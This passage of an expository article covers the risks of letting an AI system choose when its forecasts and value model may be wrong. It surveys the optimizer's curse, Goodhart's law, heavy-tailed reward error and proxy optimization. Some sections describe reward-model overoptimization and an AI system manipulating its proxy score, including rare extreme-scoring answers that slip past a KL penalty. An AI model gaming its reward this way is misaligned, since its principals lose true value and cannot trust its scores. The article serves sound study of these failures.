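# Trusting an AI system to choose when its values and predictions may be wrong

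## The parts of a delegated choice

A delegated choice is a decision that a person or organization hands to someone or something else. People have long delegated choices to doctors, pilots and fund managers, and they now delegate some to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When a system chooses by reasoning, it forecasts the outcome of each available action, scores each outcome by how good it would be, and takes the action with the best score. Both the forecasts and the scores may be wrong. How far anyone should rely on the choice depends on how large the errors are, which actions they affect, and how wide a range of actions the system considers.

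In economics, a principal is a party that has another act on its behalf. Here the principal is the person or body that decides whether to let the system choose. The measure of success is true value, meaning how good an outcome is by the standard of the people the system acts for.

### Origins of the question

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem for machines in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He described game-playing programs that gave each legal move a numerical weight and played the move with the greatest weight. Checkers programs that adjusted their weights using records of past games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener worried about using such methods outside games. A machine that learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen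 rules for victory might win on points but sacrifice national survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock. He argued that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its users need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's warning concerns the scores. The economist Herbert Simon had already questioned the other parts of a choice. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) models choice by organisms with limited ability to compute and predict. Economic theory at the time assumed a chooser with stable preferences and enough skill in calculation to find his best option, whom Simon called "economic man" in the version he published in 1955. Simon treated the limits on calculation as constraints of the problem, like the limit on how fast an animal can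 run. He proposed that a chooser look for an option that is good enough, a rule he later named satisficing.

AI researchers now call this problem robust delegation. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Robust Delegation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, used the term for cases where an agent must rely on a more capable successor to pursue its goals. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, listed three forms of the problem: a human builds an AI system, an agent relies on its own future self, or an AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself. They compared it to royal succession. The delegating agent must judge something more capable than itself, and the successor must serve goals that it can see are inconsistent.

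Both the principal and the system itself therefore have to decide whether to trust the system's choices. The system must decide whether to act on its own forecasts and scores, gather more information or hand the decision back. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits how far a reasoning system can consistently trust its own conclusions.

### A choice with three actions

Suppose a woman has a meeting in another city and asks a travel system to decide how she gets there. The system can book a train, a flight or a car. She may arrive with an hour to prepare, arrive just in time, or miss the meeting, and she values these outcomes at 100, 80 and 0 points. The train gets her there just in time on 95% of days, and otherwise she misses the meeting. The flight gets her there an hour early on 60% of days, and otherwise it is cancelled and she misses the meeting. The car gets her there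 just in time on 60% of days, and otherwise heavy traffic makes her miss the meeting.

The part of the system that forecasts these chances is the predictive model. The part that assigns the points is the value model, whether a programmer wrote it by hand or the system learned it from data. Simon kept the same pieces apart in his memorandum: a set of alternatives, a set of possible outcomes, a payoff for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given the alternative chosen. Together they give the expected value of an action, which is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

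U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

Here a is an action, s is an outcome, P(s | a) is the true probability of s if the system takes a, V(s) is the true value of s, and Σ sums over all outcomes. The train has an expected value of 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76 points. The flight has an expected value of 60 and the car 48.

The system does not have these numbers. It has its own forecast P′ and its own scores V′, and from them it computes an estimate:

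U′(a) = Σ P′(s | a) × V′(s)

The choice rule then picks the action with the highest estimate. Mathematicians write this operation as "arg max", and Demski and Garrabrant take it as the simplest model of what optimization is. If b is the action that the system picks and a* is the action with the highest true expected value, the regret of the choice is

regret = U(a*) − U(b)

Regret does not depend on luck on the day. Booking the flight gives the system a regret of 76 − 60 = 16 points even if the plane lands early, and booking the train gives it a regret of zero even if the train breaks down.

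A regret of 16 points can arise in several ways. The table gives the system's estimates under different errors, with the true expected values in the top row.

| Case | Train | Flight | Car | System picks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 76 | 60 | 48 | Train | 0 |
| Forecast wrong: flight arrives on 90% of days | 76 | 90 | 48 | Flight | 16 |
| Score wrong: "just in time" worth 60 points | 57 | 60 | 36 | Flight | 16 |
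| Both slightly wrong: flight arrives on 70% of days, "just in time" worth 70 points | 66.5 | 70 | 42 | Flight | 16 |

In the bottom row, neither error alone would have changed the booking. The train still leads by 76 to 70 with the faulty forecast and the true scores, and by 66.5 to 60 with the faulty scores and the true forecast. Both parts would therefore have passed a test that checked each one separately and looked only at whether its errors change the decision.

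Errors in the two models can also cancel out. If the predictive model puts the flight's reliability at 90%, as in the second row, and the value model gives an early arrival only 80 points, the flight scores 72 and the train 76. The system then books the train, which is the right choice, even though both models are wrong. A record of good choices is therefore weaker evidence that the models are sound than it seems, because changing one model can expose an error in the other. The two errors also need different repairs. Cancellation records would correct the forecast, but no amount of flight data would show how much the traveller minds arriving with no time to spare.

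### Three meanings of trust

A principal who says she trusts the system's choice may mean that its estimates are accurate, that it ranks the options correctly, or that its mistakes cannot harm her beyond a known limit. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

Suppose the value model adds 50 points to every outcome's score. The probabilities for each action sum to 1, so each action's estimate rises by 50, and the system puts the train at 126, the flight at 110 and the car at 98. Every estimate is badly wrong, but their order is unchanged, so the system still books the train and the regret is zero. Multiplying every score by the same positive number wouldn't change the choice either.

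The error would still matter for some uses of the scores. Suppose the traveller could attend by video instead, at a true value of 80 points. She ought to stay at home, because the best journey is worth only 76, but she would go to the station if she relied on a system that reported 126 points for the train. Correct ranking is enough for choosing among the options the system compared, but the winning score itself must be accurate if someone compares it with an option outside that list.

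Nearly accurate estimates can also produce the wrong order. If a second train were worth 75 points, an error of one point in each estimate could place it above the better one. Choosing it would lose the principal only one point, which few principals would mind. For most practical purposes, a principal needs a limit on the loss, which is a weaker requirement than a perfect ranking.

### The basic guarantee

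A limit on the loss follows from a limit on the errors. Assume that the estimate for every available action lies within e points of its true expected value. With a* the best action and b the action that the system picks, four lines are enough:

1. U(a*) ≤ U′(a*) + e, because the estimate for a* is at most e too low.
2. U′(a*) ≤ U′(b), because the system picked the action with the highest estimate.
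3. U′(b) ≤ U(b) + e, because the estimate for b is at most e too high.
4. Therefore U(a*) − U(b) ≤ 2e.

The regret is at most twice the largest error. In the bottom row of the table, the largest error is 10 points, for the flight, so the bound is 20, and the actual regret is 16. No better general bound exists under this assumption. If the system underrates an action worth 76 points by 10 and overrates an action worth 56 by 10, both score 66, and if it picks the second, it loses the full 20. By the same reasoning, an action whose estimate exceeds all others by more than 2e must be the best.

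The size of e depends on both models. Suppose the value model is off by at most d points on any outcome, the forecast for any action misplaces at most a share t of the probability, and true values span a range of R points. Each estimate is then within d + t × R of the truth. On a 100-point scale, a forecast that misplaces 10% of the probability can add as much error as a value model that is off by 10 points. If the scale includes catastrophes, R is very large, and even a slight error in the forecast may make the guarantee too weak to rule out much.

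The bound has long been known in the study of sequential decisions. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, sharpened a result they credit to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. They considered an endless series of choices in which each step of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a fraction g. If the estimated value of every action in every situation is within e of the true value, the total loss is at most 2e/(1 − g). When g is zero, only the first choice counts, and the bound is 2e.

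Singh and Yee gave two cautions that also apply to the simple case. First, a system can stay within the bound on lost points and still fail the task completely, if reaching the goal scores only slightly more than never reaching it. Second, nobody can measure e directly, because that requires the true values that the estimates stand in for. Their paper gives a substitute that a system can compute, but the calculation requires true payoffs, either known or observed. The substitute therefore helps when the doubt is about long-run consequences, but not when the principal doubts the value model.

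### Why a small average error is not enough

The proof requires the error limit to hold for two actions, the best one and the one the system picks. Nobody knows in advance which those will be, so the assumption has to cover every action. Tests usually measure something weaker, the average error over a sample of cases.

A system might have 1,000 available actions and estimate the value of 999 of them exactly. The best of these is worth 76 points. The remaining action is worth nothing, but a flaw in the value model leads the system to estimate its value at 100 points. The average error is a tenth of a point, which would look excellent in a test report. But a system that compares all 1,000 actions picks the overvalued one every time, and the regret is 76 points. The guarantee still holds, but because the largest error is 100 points, it only limits the regret to 200 points.

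A low average error protects someone who picks at random, because a random draw from the 1,000 actions has only a 0.1% chance of hitting the flawed one. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking blindly from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. The protection is lost when the system searches for the highest score. If it draws several actions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, it chooses the flawed action whenever that action is drawn. That happens about 1% of the time with 10 draws, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, even though the value model and its average error stay the same. Even when no estimate is grossly wrong, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. This milder form of the effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

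*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Best-of-N sampling mathematically. In this widely used method, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A reward model is a value model that developers train on human or AI judgments. The paper measures the reward model's error as an average squared error over the base distribution, meaning the answers the language model would give, and how often, before anyone optimizes for a score. Developers can reduce that error by training the reward model on typical answers. Unusual answers barely affect the average, but a large N brings more of them into the comparison.

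The resulting limit on regret has two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, since a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows with the square root of N multiplied by the reward model's typical error, so quadrupling the number of candidates doubles it. Actual regret can be well below an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues constructed worst cases in which it does grow at about that rate. A particular reward model may do much better. In one of their experiments, on a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first as N increased and then declined, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers stayed high. The value of N at which accuracy starts to fall can differ from prompt to prompt, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know in practice.

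## Why the option that looks best is usually overrated

The optimizer's curse affects even estimates that are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this with three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each option separately, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 points. An analyst who picks that option and believes its estimate therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 points on average.

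Smith and Winkler called the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate the "expected disappointment". It arises because an option is more likely to rank first if its value is greatly overestimated. The general argument does not require a normal distribution or independent errors. As before, a* is the best action, b is the action the system picks, U is true expected value and U′ is the system's estimate of U.

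1. U′(b) ≥ U′(a*), because the system picks the highest estimate.
2. U′(a*) averages U(a*), because the estimates are right on average.
3. Therefore U′(b) averages at least U(a*), and b cannot be worth more than U(a*).

It also follows that average regret is never larger than expected disappointment, and it can be much smaller. With three worthless options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 points and the regret is zero, because no better option was available.

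### How large the effect is

With n options of equal true value and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, the expected disappointment is approximately

σ × √(2 ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula runs high when n is small. With σ = 1 it gives 1.48 for three options, where the exact figure is 0.85, and 2.61 for 30 options, where the exact figure is 2.04. For 1,000 options it gives 3.72 against an exact 3.24. Growth is slow under normal noise, but it never stops, so a longer search always makes the winning estimate less believable.

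The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, again with noise of 1 point.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of an error in the simulation, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1 point. The corrected figures decline much more slowly, and an analyst who picks the best option nearly three times in four still overestimates the chosen option by about half a point.

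Oil companies had the same problem at auctions. Several companies estimate the value of the same tract of land and bid accordingly, so the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Economists call the result the winner's curse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote in a 1971 paper, quoted in Athenarium's *The winner-loser*, that a bidder whose estimates are right on average "tends to win at the worst times". The economist Richard Thaler distinguished between winners that lose money and winners that only earn less than their experts predicted. The optimizer's curse differs in that one chooser estimates many options, rather than many bidders estimating one object.

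### When the wrong option wins

An option can turn out worse than estimated and still be the right choice. If the noise is independent and equally large for every option, and the chooser has no other information that separates them, the option with the highest estimate is still the best pick. The inflated estimate then does harm only when the chooser compares it with something outside the list, as with the traveller who could have attended by video.

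The reply fails when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a raffle winner can choose one prize from a table with one book and n widgets. The book is worth 10 points to her and each widget is worth 1. She knows books well, so the error in her estimate of the book's value has a standard deviation of 1. She knows little about widgets, so the errors in her estimates of their values have a standard deviation of 4.

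With one widget available, she prefers it to the book only about 1.5% of the time, because a widget needs an error of roughly 9 points, more than two standard deviations, to overtake the book. But each additional widget is another chance for such an error. With 10 widgets she picks a widget about 13% of the time, with 56 about half the time, and with 200 about 86% of the time. Each time she picks a widget, her regret is 9 points. Although none of her estimates is biased, she would have done better by ignoring the widgets.

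Many real choices resemble the raffle, because the options people know least about are often numerous. A system that searches widely will compare a few well-understood actions with many poorly understood ones. The action that looks best will often be a poorly understood one, even if those actions are worse on average.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the chooser knew beforehand. That earlier knowledge takes the form of a prior, a probability distribution over how good such options usually are. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the correction is

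adjusted estimate = m + w × (estimate − m)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Here m is the average of the prior, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate toward m, which statisticians call shrinkage. The pull is strongest for the noisiest estimates.

Suppose records of past raffles show that prizes average 2 points with a standard deviation of 4, so the prior variance is 16. The weight on the book's estimate is then 16/17, or about 0.94, and the weight on a widget's is 16/32, or 0.5. If the winner estimates the book at 10, the adjusted estimate is about 9.5. A widget would need a raw estimate of about 17 to match that. With 56 widgets, a widget now has the highest adjusted estimate in fewer than 1% of raffles, and it would take more than 20,000 widgets to bring that share back to half.

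Shrinkage also removes the disappointment. The adjusted estimate is the average true value of options with the same original estimate, so it already allows for luck, however many options the chooser compares. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, they all shrink by the same proportion and the ranking does not change, so picking the highest original estimate works in that case.

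The correction depends on the prior and the noise model being right. If the raffle winner wrongly believes that her widget estimates are as good as her book estimates, both get a weight of 0.94, so the ranking doesn't change and, with 56 widgets, she still picks a widget about half the time. An overconfident prior causes a different error. If she believes that prize values have a standard deviation of only half a point around 2, the book's weight falls to 0.2 and its estimate of 10 shrinks to 3.6. She would then give up a book worth 10 for 5 points in cash. So a principal who accepts a system's choice because the system has corrected for the curse is trusting its prior and noise model instead of its estimates.

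Data can supply part of the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a paper on decision trees that the blogger co-wrote, published a year after Smith and Winkler's. Both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the options themselves as evidence of how much options vary. If the noise is known, for example, an analyst can subtract its variance from the variance of the estimates and treat the remainder as real variation. The method needs a group of comparable options, and someone has to decide which options belong in it.

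### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the same point to donors in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some donors roughly estimated how much good each charity did per dollar and gave to the one with the highest estimate. Karnofsky objected that this method gives no credit for solid evidence. In his example, ranking restaurants by average rating puts one with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, though most people would trust the second rating more.

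A beer-rating site corrected for small numbers of reviews by treating each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would then be rated about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would be rated about 4.70. Karnofsky noted that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and he believed it had previously used a larger number that produced very different rankings.

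He then considered extravagant claims. Let the prior for the value of an action have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its noise also has a standard deviation of X. The weight is 1/(1 + X²), so the adjusted estimate is

X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, larger claims are worth less after shrinking. This answers the puzzle of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small sum and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

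The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the noise grows as fast as the claim. If it stayed at 1, the adjusted estimate would be X/2 and would keep rising. The second is the normal prior, which treats outstanding actions as extremely rare. A donor who thinks that a few charities really are hundreds of times better than average would discount large claims less. Karnofsky concluded that a sound adjustment usually requires judgment as well as calculation. For a charity that treats intestinal worms, for example, he could not say whether the right comparison group was other deworming charities, health charities or all charities.

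Relying on informal judgment doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic (2019) pointed out in a post on charitable giving that comparing funding opportunities informally still involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimization. A donor who picks the charity that feels best has also selected the most favorable of several noisy impressions.

### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

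A chooser without a reliable prior can still get a fair estimate of the winner's value by making two independent sets of estimates, using the first to pick an option and the second to estimate that option's value. With three worthless options, luck in the first set decides which one wins, but the errors in the second set are independent of that luck, so the winner's second estimate averages zero.

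AI researchers developed this idea for Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, the program moves its estimate for the action it just took toward the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and the update copies the excess into the estimate for the earlier action. Later updates spread the excess to even earlier actions.

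van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, examined how much this matters in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games with a neural network. They proved that the errors need not be random. If all m actions in a situation are equally valuable, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have an average square of C > 0, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In one demonstration they fitted curves to exact values at a few sampled points, with no noise at all, and the highest curve still lay above the truth almost everywhere.

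In the games, DQN consistently overestimated the scores it would earn, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimation, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. The size of the error varied between actions and situations, so it could change which action ranked first. A modified program, Double DQN, used one network to select the next action and an older copy to evaluate it. Its estimates were much more accurate, and it scored much higher on several games. This is good evidence that overestimation had worsened DQN's choices as well as its estimates.

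Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation because it evaluates its chosen actions with an older copy of its network, which shares many of the same mistakes. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of estimates on separately drawn samples of experience, and used each set to evaluate the actions the other selected. Across 57 Atari games, their program reduced overestimation further than Double DQN did and outperformed it on 47.

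A second estimate corrects the value reported for the top-ranked option, but it cannot by itself improve the choice. In the raffle with 56 widgets, the first set of estimates would still rank a widget first half the time. The second estimate of that widget would average 1 point, which might prompt the raffle winner to reconsider the book. The method also can't correct an error that both sets of estimates share. If a value model wrongly rewards some feature of an outcome, a second forecast scored by the same model will repeat the mistake.

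### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns shared errors of this kind. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is a proxy, which a chooser optimizes in place of true value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms, according to why the proxy and the goal diverge.

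In the regressional form, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional as players than in height. The optimizer's curse is a case of this form, which Demski and Garrabrant consider the easiest to overcome because Bayesian correction applies to it.

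The extremal form of Goodhart's law appears when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Height helps ordinary basketball players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A prior and a noise model built from data on ordinary players would not have predicted this, so they would not correct for it.

Causal failures occur when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better, and measuring length more precisely would not help.

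The adversarial form requires another party with a reason to manipulate the proxy. In an example from Karnofsky's post, donors fund whichever charity has the highest estimated value, which gives charities an incentive to advertise high-value programs and withhold details that would lower the estimate. An AI system can also manipulate the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for such strategies and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger ones.

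### When extreme scores are mostly error

Shrinkage with a normal noise model assumes that very large errors almost never happen. Without that assumption, whether strong selection still helps depends on how quickly extreme true values and extreme errors become rare. Under a power law, they become rare slowly. For example, if the chance of a value above x is 1/x³, exceeding a threshold ten times as high is only a thousand times less likely. Under a normal distribution, values 1 standard deviation from the mean are common, but values 10 standard deviations away practically never occur.

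A proxy score is the sum of true value and error. A very high score therefore requires a very high true value, a very large error, or some of each, and whichever has the heavier tail usually contributes most of the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) prove theorems based on this idea. Both papers study what happens when a chooser accepts only options that score above a threshold and the threshold rises.

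The table gives the main results for errors that are independent of true value. V is true value, X is the error and P is probability. One condition uses the term subexponential, which describes a kind of heavy tail. For large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does, so a large sum nearly always comes from one large draw.

| True value V | Error X | Result as the threshold rises | Source |
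|---|---|---|---|
| Finite average, no upper limit | P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows, as with normal noise | Average true value of accepted options grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Power law, density falling as 1/v^γ, γ > 3 | Power law, density falling as 1/x^β, with β > γ | Correlation between score and true value among accepted options approaches 1 | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law, as above | Power law, β > 3, with γ > β and γ − β ≠ 2 | The same correlation becomes negative, then fades to zero | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
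| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Average true value levels off below 1 | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Finite average, and for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 | Subexponential | Average true value falls back to that of a random pick | Kwa and colleagues |

In the last row, the error's tail must be heavier than the true value's by more than a factor of t. The accepted options have enormous scores but are no better than options drawn at random, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart".

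As long as the error is independent of true value, selecting options that score above a threshold does at least as well on average as picking at random, because a higher true value never lowers an option's chance of clearing the threshold. But a strict threshold can still do worse than a milder one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted a case with power-law errors and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold increased, the average true value of the selected options first rose and then dropped sharply to its starting level.

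When a proxy's errors have thick tails, a rough guide to how narrowly it can be used to select options depends on its correlation with the goal. At a correlation of 0.9, choosing more narrowly than the top 49% of options may already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are pessimistic for some cases. In one example, where true value also followed a power law but with a thinner tail than the error's, the harm began only at around the top one in four million.

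### Errors that depend on true value

It is a strong assumption that an option's error is independent of its true value, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. Without it, choosing the highest-scoring option can be worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has thicker tails where true value is lower. As the chooser raises the score required for acceptance, more of the accepted options are terrible, and their average true value falls without limit.

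Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence between true value and error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and true value has the larger variance, selection keeps improving the outcome whatever their correlation. This can fail when the error has the larger variance. Suppose true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance, a measure of how they vary together, is −1.5. Then each 1-point rise in the score goes with an average fall of 0.25 points in true value, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

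Kwa and colleagues give another example without heavy tails. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score's error has a standard deviation of 2 for options with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The score is right on average at every level of true value. But if the chooser accepts only options with very high scores, almost all of them will be middling options with large positive errors, because options whose true value is that high are much rarer.

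A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such errors might arise in a deployed system. A recommendation program shows content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever the user has already seen. The proxy has the user's original tastes right but underestimates how fast they shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the proxy's correlation with the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the model as very simplified and do not offer it as compelling evidence about real systems. Still, picking the top scorer in this model lost nearly all of the achievable satisfaction, despite a correlation that most testers would find reassuring.

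### What anyone can know about the tails

Developers often limit selection by penalizing a language model for moving too far from its base distribution. They usually measure that distance by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty gives no protection in principle if the reward model's scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ under the base distribution. The model can add at least 10 points to its average score by giving 1% of its answers scores above 1,000, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. It can get a similar gain at a divergence of only about 0.0003 by giving one answer in 100,000 a score above a million. Almost every answer is then the same as before, and so is the average true value. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above x is e^−x, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

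The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were approximately normal, and a targeted search for high-scoring text raised scores only slightly, even far from the base distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed that optimizing against a reward model can make answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward model's error is not independent of the true value.

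Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization becomes harmful, that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore accept a limit on optimization. The theorems support the first claim well, because the turning point depends on the distributions of true value and error, and developers usually observe neither. The theorems support the second claim less well, because they show what follows from each kind of tail but not how common heavy tails are in real applications, a question Majka and El-Mhamdi leave to future work.

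Testing can reduce uncertainty only about the range of answers it covers. A random sample of 16,000 answers provides little information about scores that occur less than once in 16,000 answers, but a more intensive search would reach them.

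## What strong optimization does to a flawed value model

A value model can also be structurally wrong, leaving out something people care about or giving it the wrong weight. Measuring the included things more precisely does not correct such an error, because the system still scores every action with the same mistaken model. The amount of harm depends on what the system can gain by giving up things the model undervalues.

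### Value models that leave something out

The designers of a program that recommends online content may care about ad revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the program might optimize only revenue and engagement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) modelled this case, giving the four attributes equal weight. As the program optimized revenue and engagement, true value rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Optimizing any other pair of attributes also led to a loss in the end.

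In their general model, the principal wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The proxy includes some attributes and ignores the rest. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the system settles on a state in which an omitted attribute is above its floor.
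2. Lowering that attribute slightly frees resources and leaves the proxy score unchanged.
3. Spending those resources on an included attribute raises the proxy score.
4. The original state therefore did not have the highest proxy score, so the system would not have settled there.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, works through a case with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and resources limit the two to

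2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of a good takes twice as many resources as the unit before. The best state has about 3.32 of each good and is worth 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, and a system that can measure only happiness maximizes x. The table shows one route the system could take.

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
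| 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy score improves in every row. In the first step, the system spends spare resources, and true value rises too, so a principal who watched only that step would have good reason to think the proxy was working. After that, the system has to take resources from beauty. When happiness reaches 4, each small gain in happiness removes four times as much beauty, and at the end it removes nineteen times as much.

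### When an omission does harm

A low floor for beauty would make the outcome far worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value down to any level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Second, for every level of true value u, the set of states that resources allow and that are worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that resources don't allow or that is worth less than u.

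Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because compactness can hold even when optimization does no harm, if the floors are high. For example, if the two-good world starts with 2 of each good, true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so the principal is better off for having used the proxy. The condition also excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit, which makes it too strong. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of states. The system makes the same mistake as before, but compactness fails.

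Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best state have at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce a best state, so regret is positive. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature be above its floor today, and that its fall to the floor would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Maximizing the proxy is then eventually worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds if the world starts at 3 and 3, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if the world starts at 2 and 2.

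Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof already shows that the system drives omitted features to their floors, and the condition adds that the resulting world is worse than the present one. The condition is still useful because the principal can ask, for each feature the value model leaves out, whether the world would be worse than it is now if that feature fell to its floor. The principal can't tell from the answer when the harm would begin, since neither paper's results establish how fast the system moves. Neth also notes that a system with too little control over the world might never push the omitted features to their floors.

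These results concern a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a principal can get steady improvement by updating the proxy often, if the system changes the world slowly and wastes no resources. Each new proxy must cover the attributes that currently add the most true value for the resources they use. Neth replies that a principal who could measure all the attributes, and how much each one matters, would hardly need a proxy.

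### Value models with the wrong weights

A wrong weight can do much less damage than an omission. Suppose the system in the two-good example counts both goods but gives happiness twice its proper weight. It chooses 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, worth 6.47, and the regret is only 0.17. The regret rises to 1.60 if happiness gets ten times its proper weight, and to 2.40 if the system leaves beauty out. Small weighting errors do little damage because each further unit of happiness takes more resources than the last, so the system doesn't put nearly everything into happiness until the weights are badly wrong.

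That protection is missing when a system can collect a misplaced reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can stay at an instrumental goal, useful only as a step toward something else, or go on to a terminal goal, valuable in itself. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward M, but the system then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal.

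Suppose M is 100 and the system can reach the terminal goal once every 1,000 steps. Pursuing that goal earns an average of 0.1 points per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The system therefore stays and never achieves anything of value. A person who enjoys saving money a little too much, and so never spends any, makes the same mistake. A check that compared the two rewards might pass this value model, because the model correctly ranks the terminal goal far above the instrumental one.

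### How much a value model must contain to be safe

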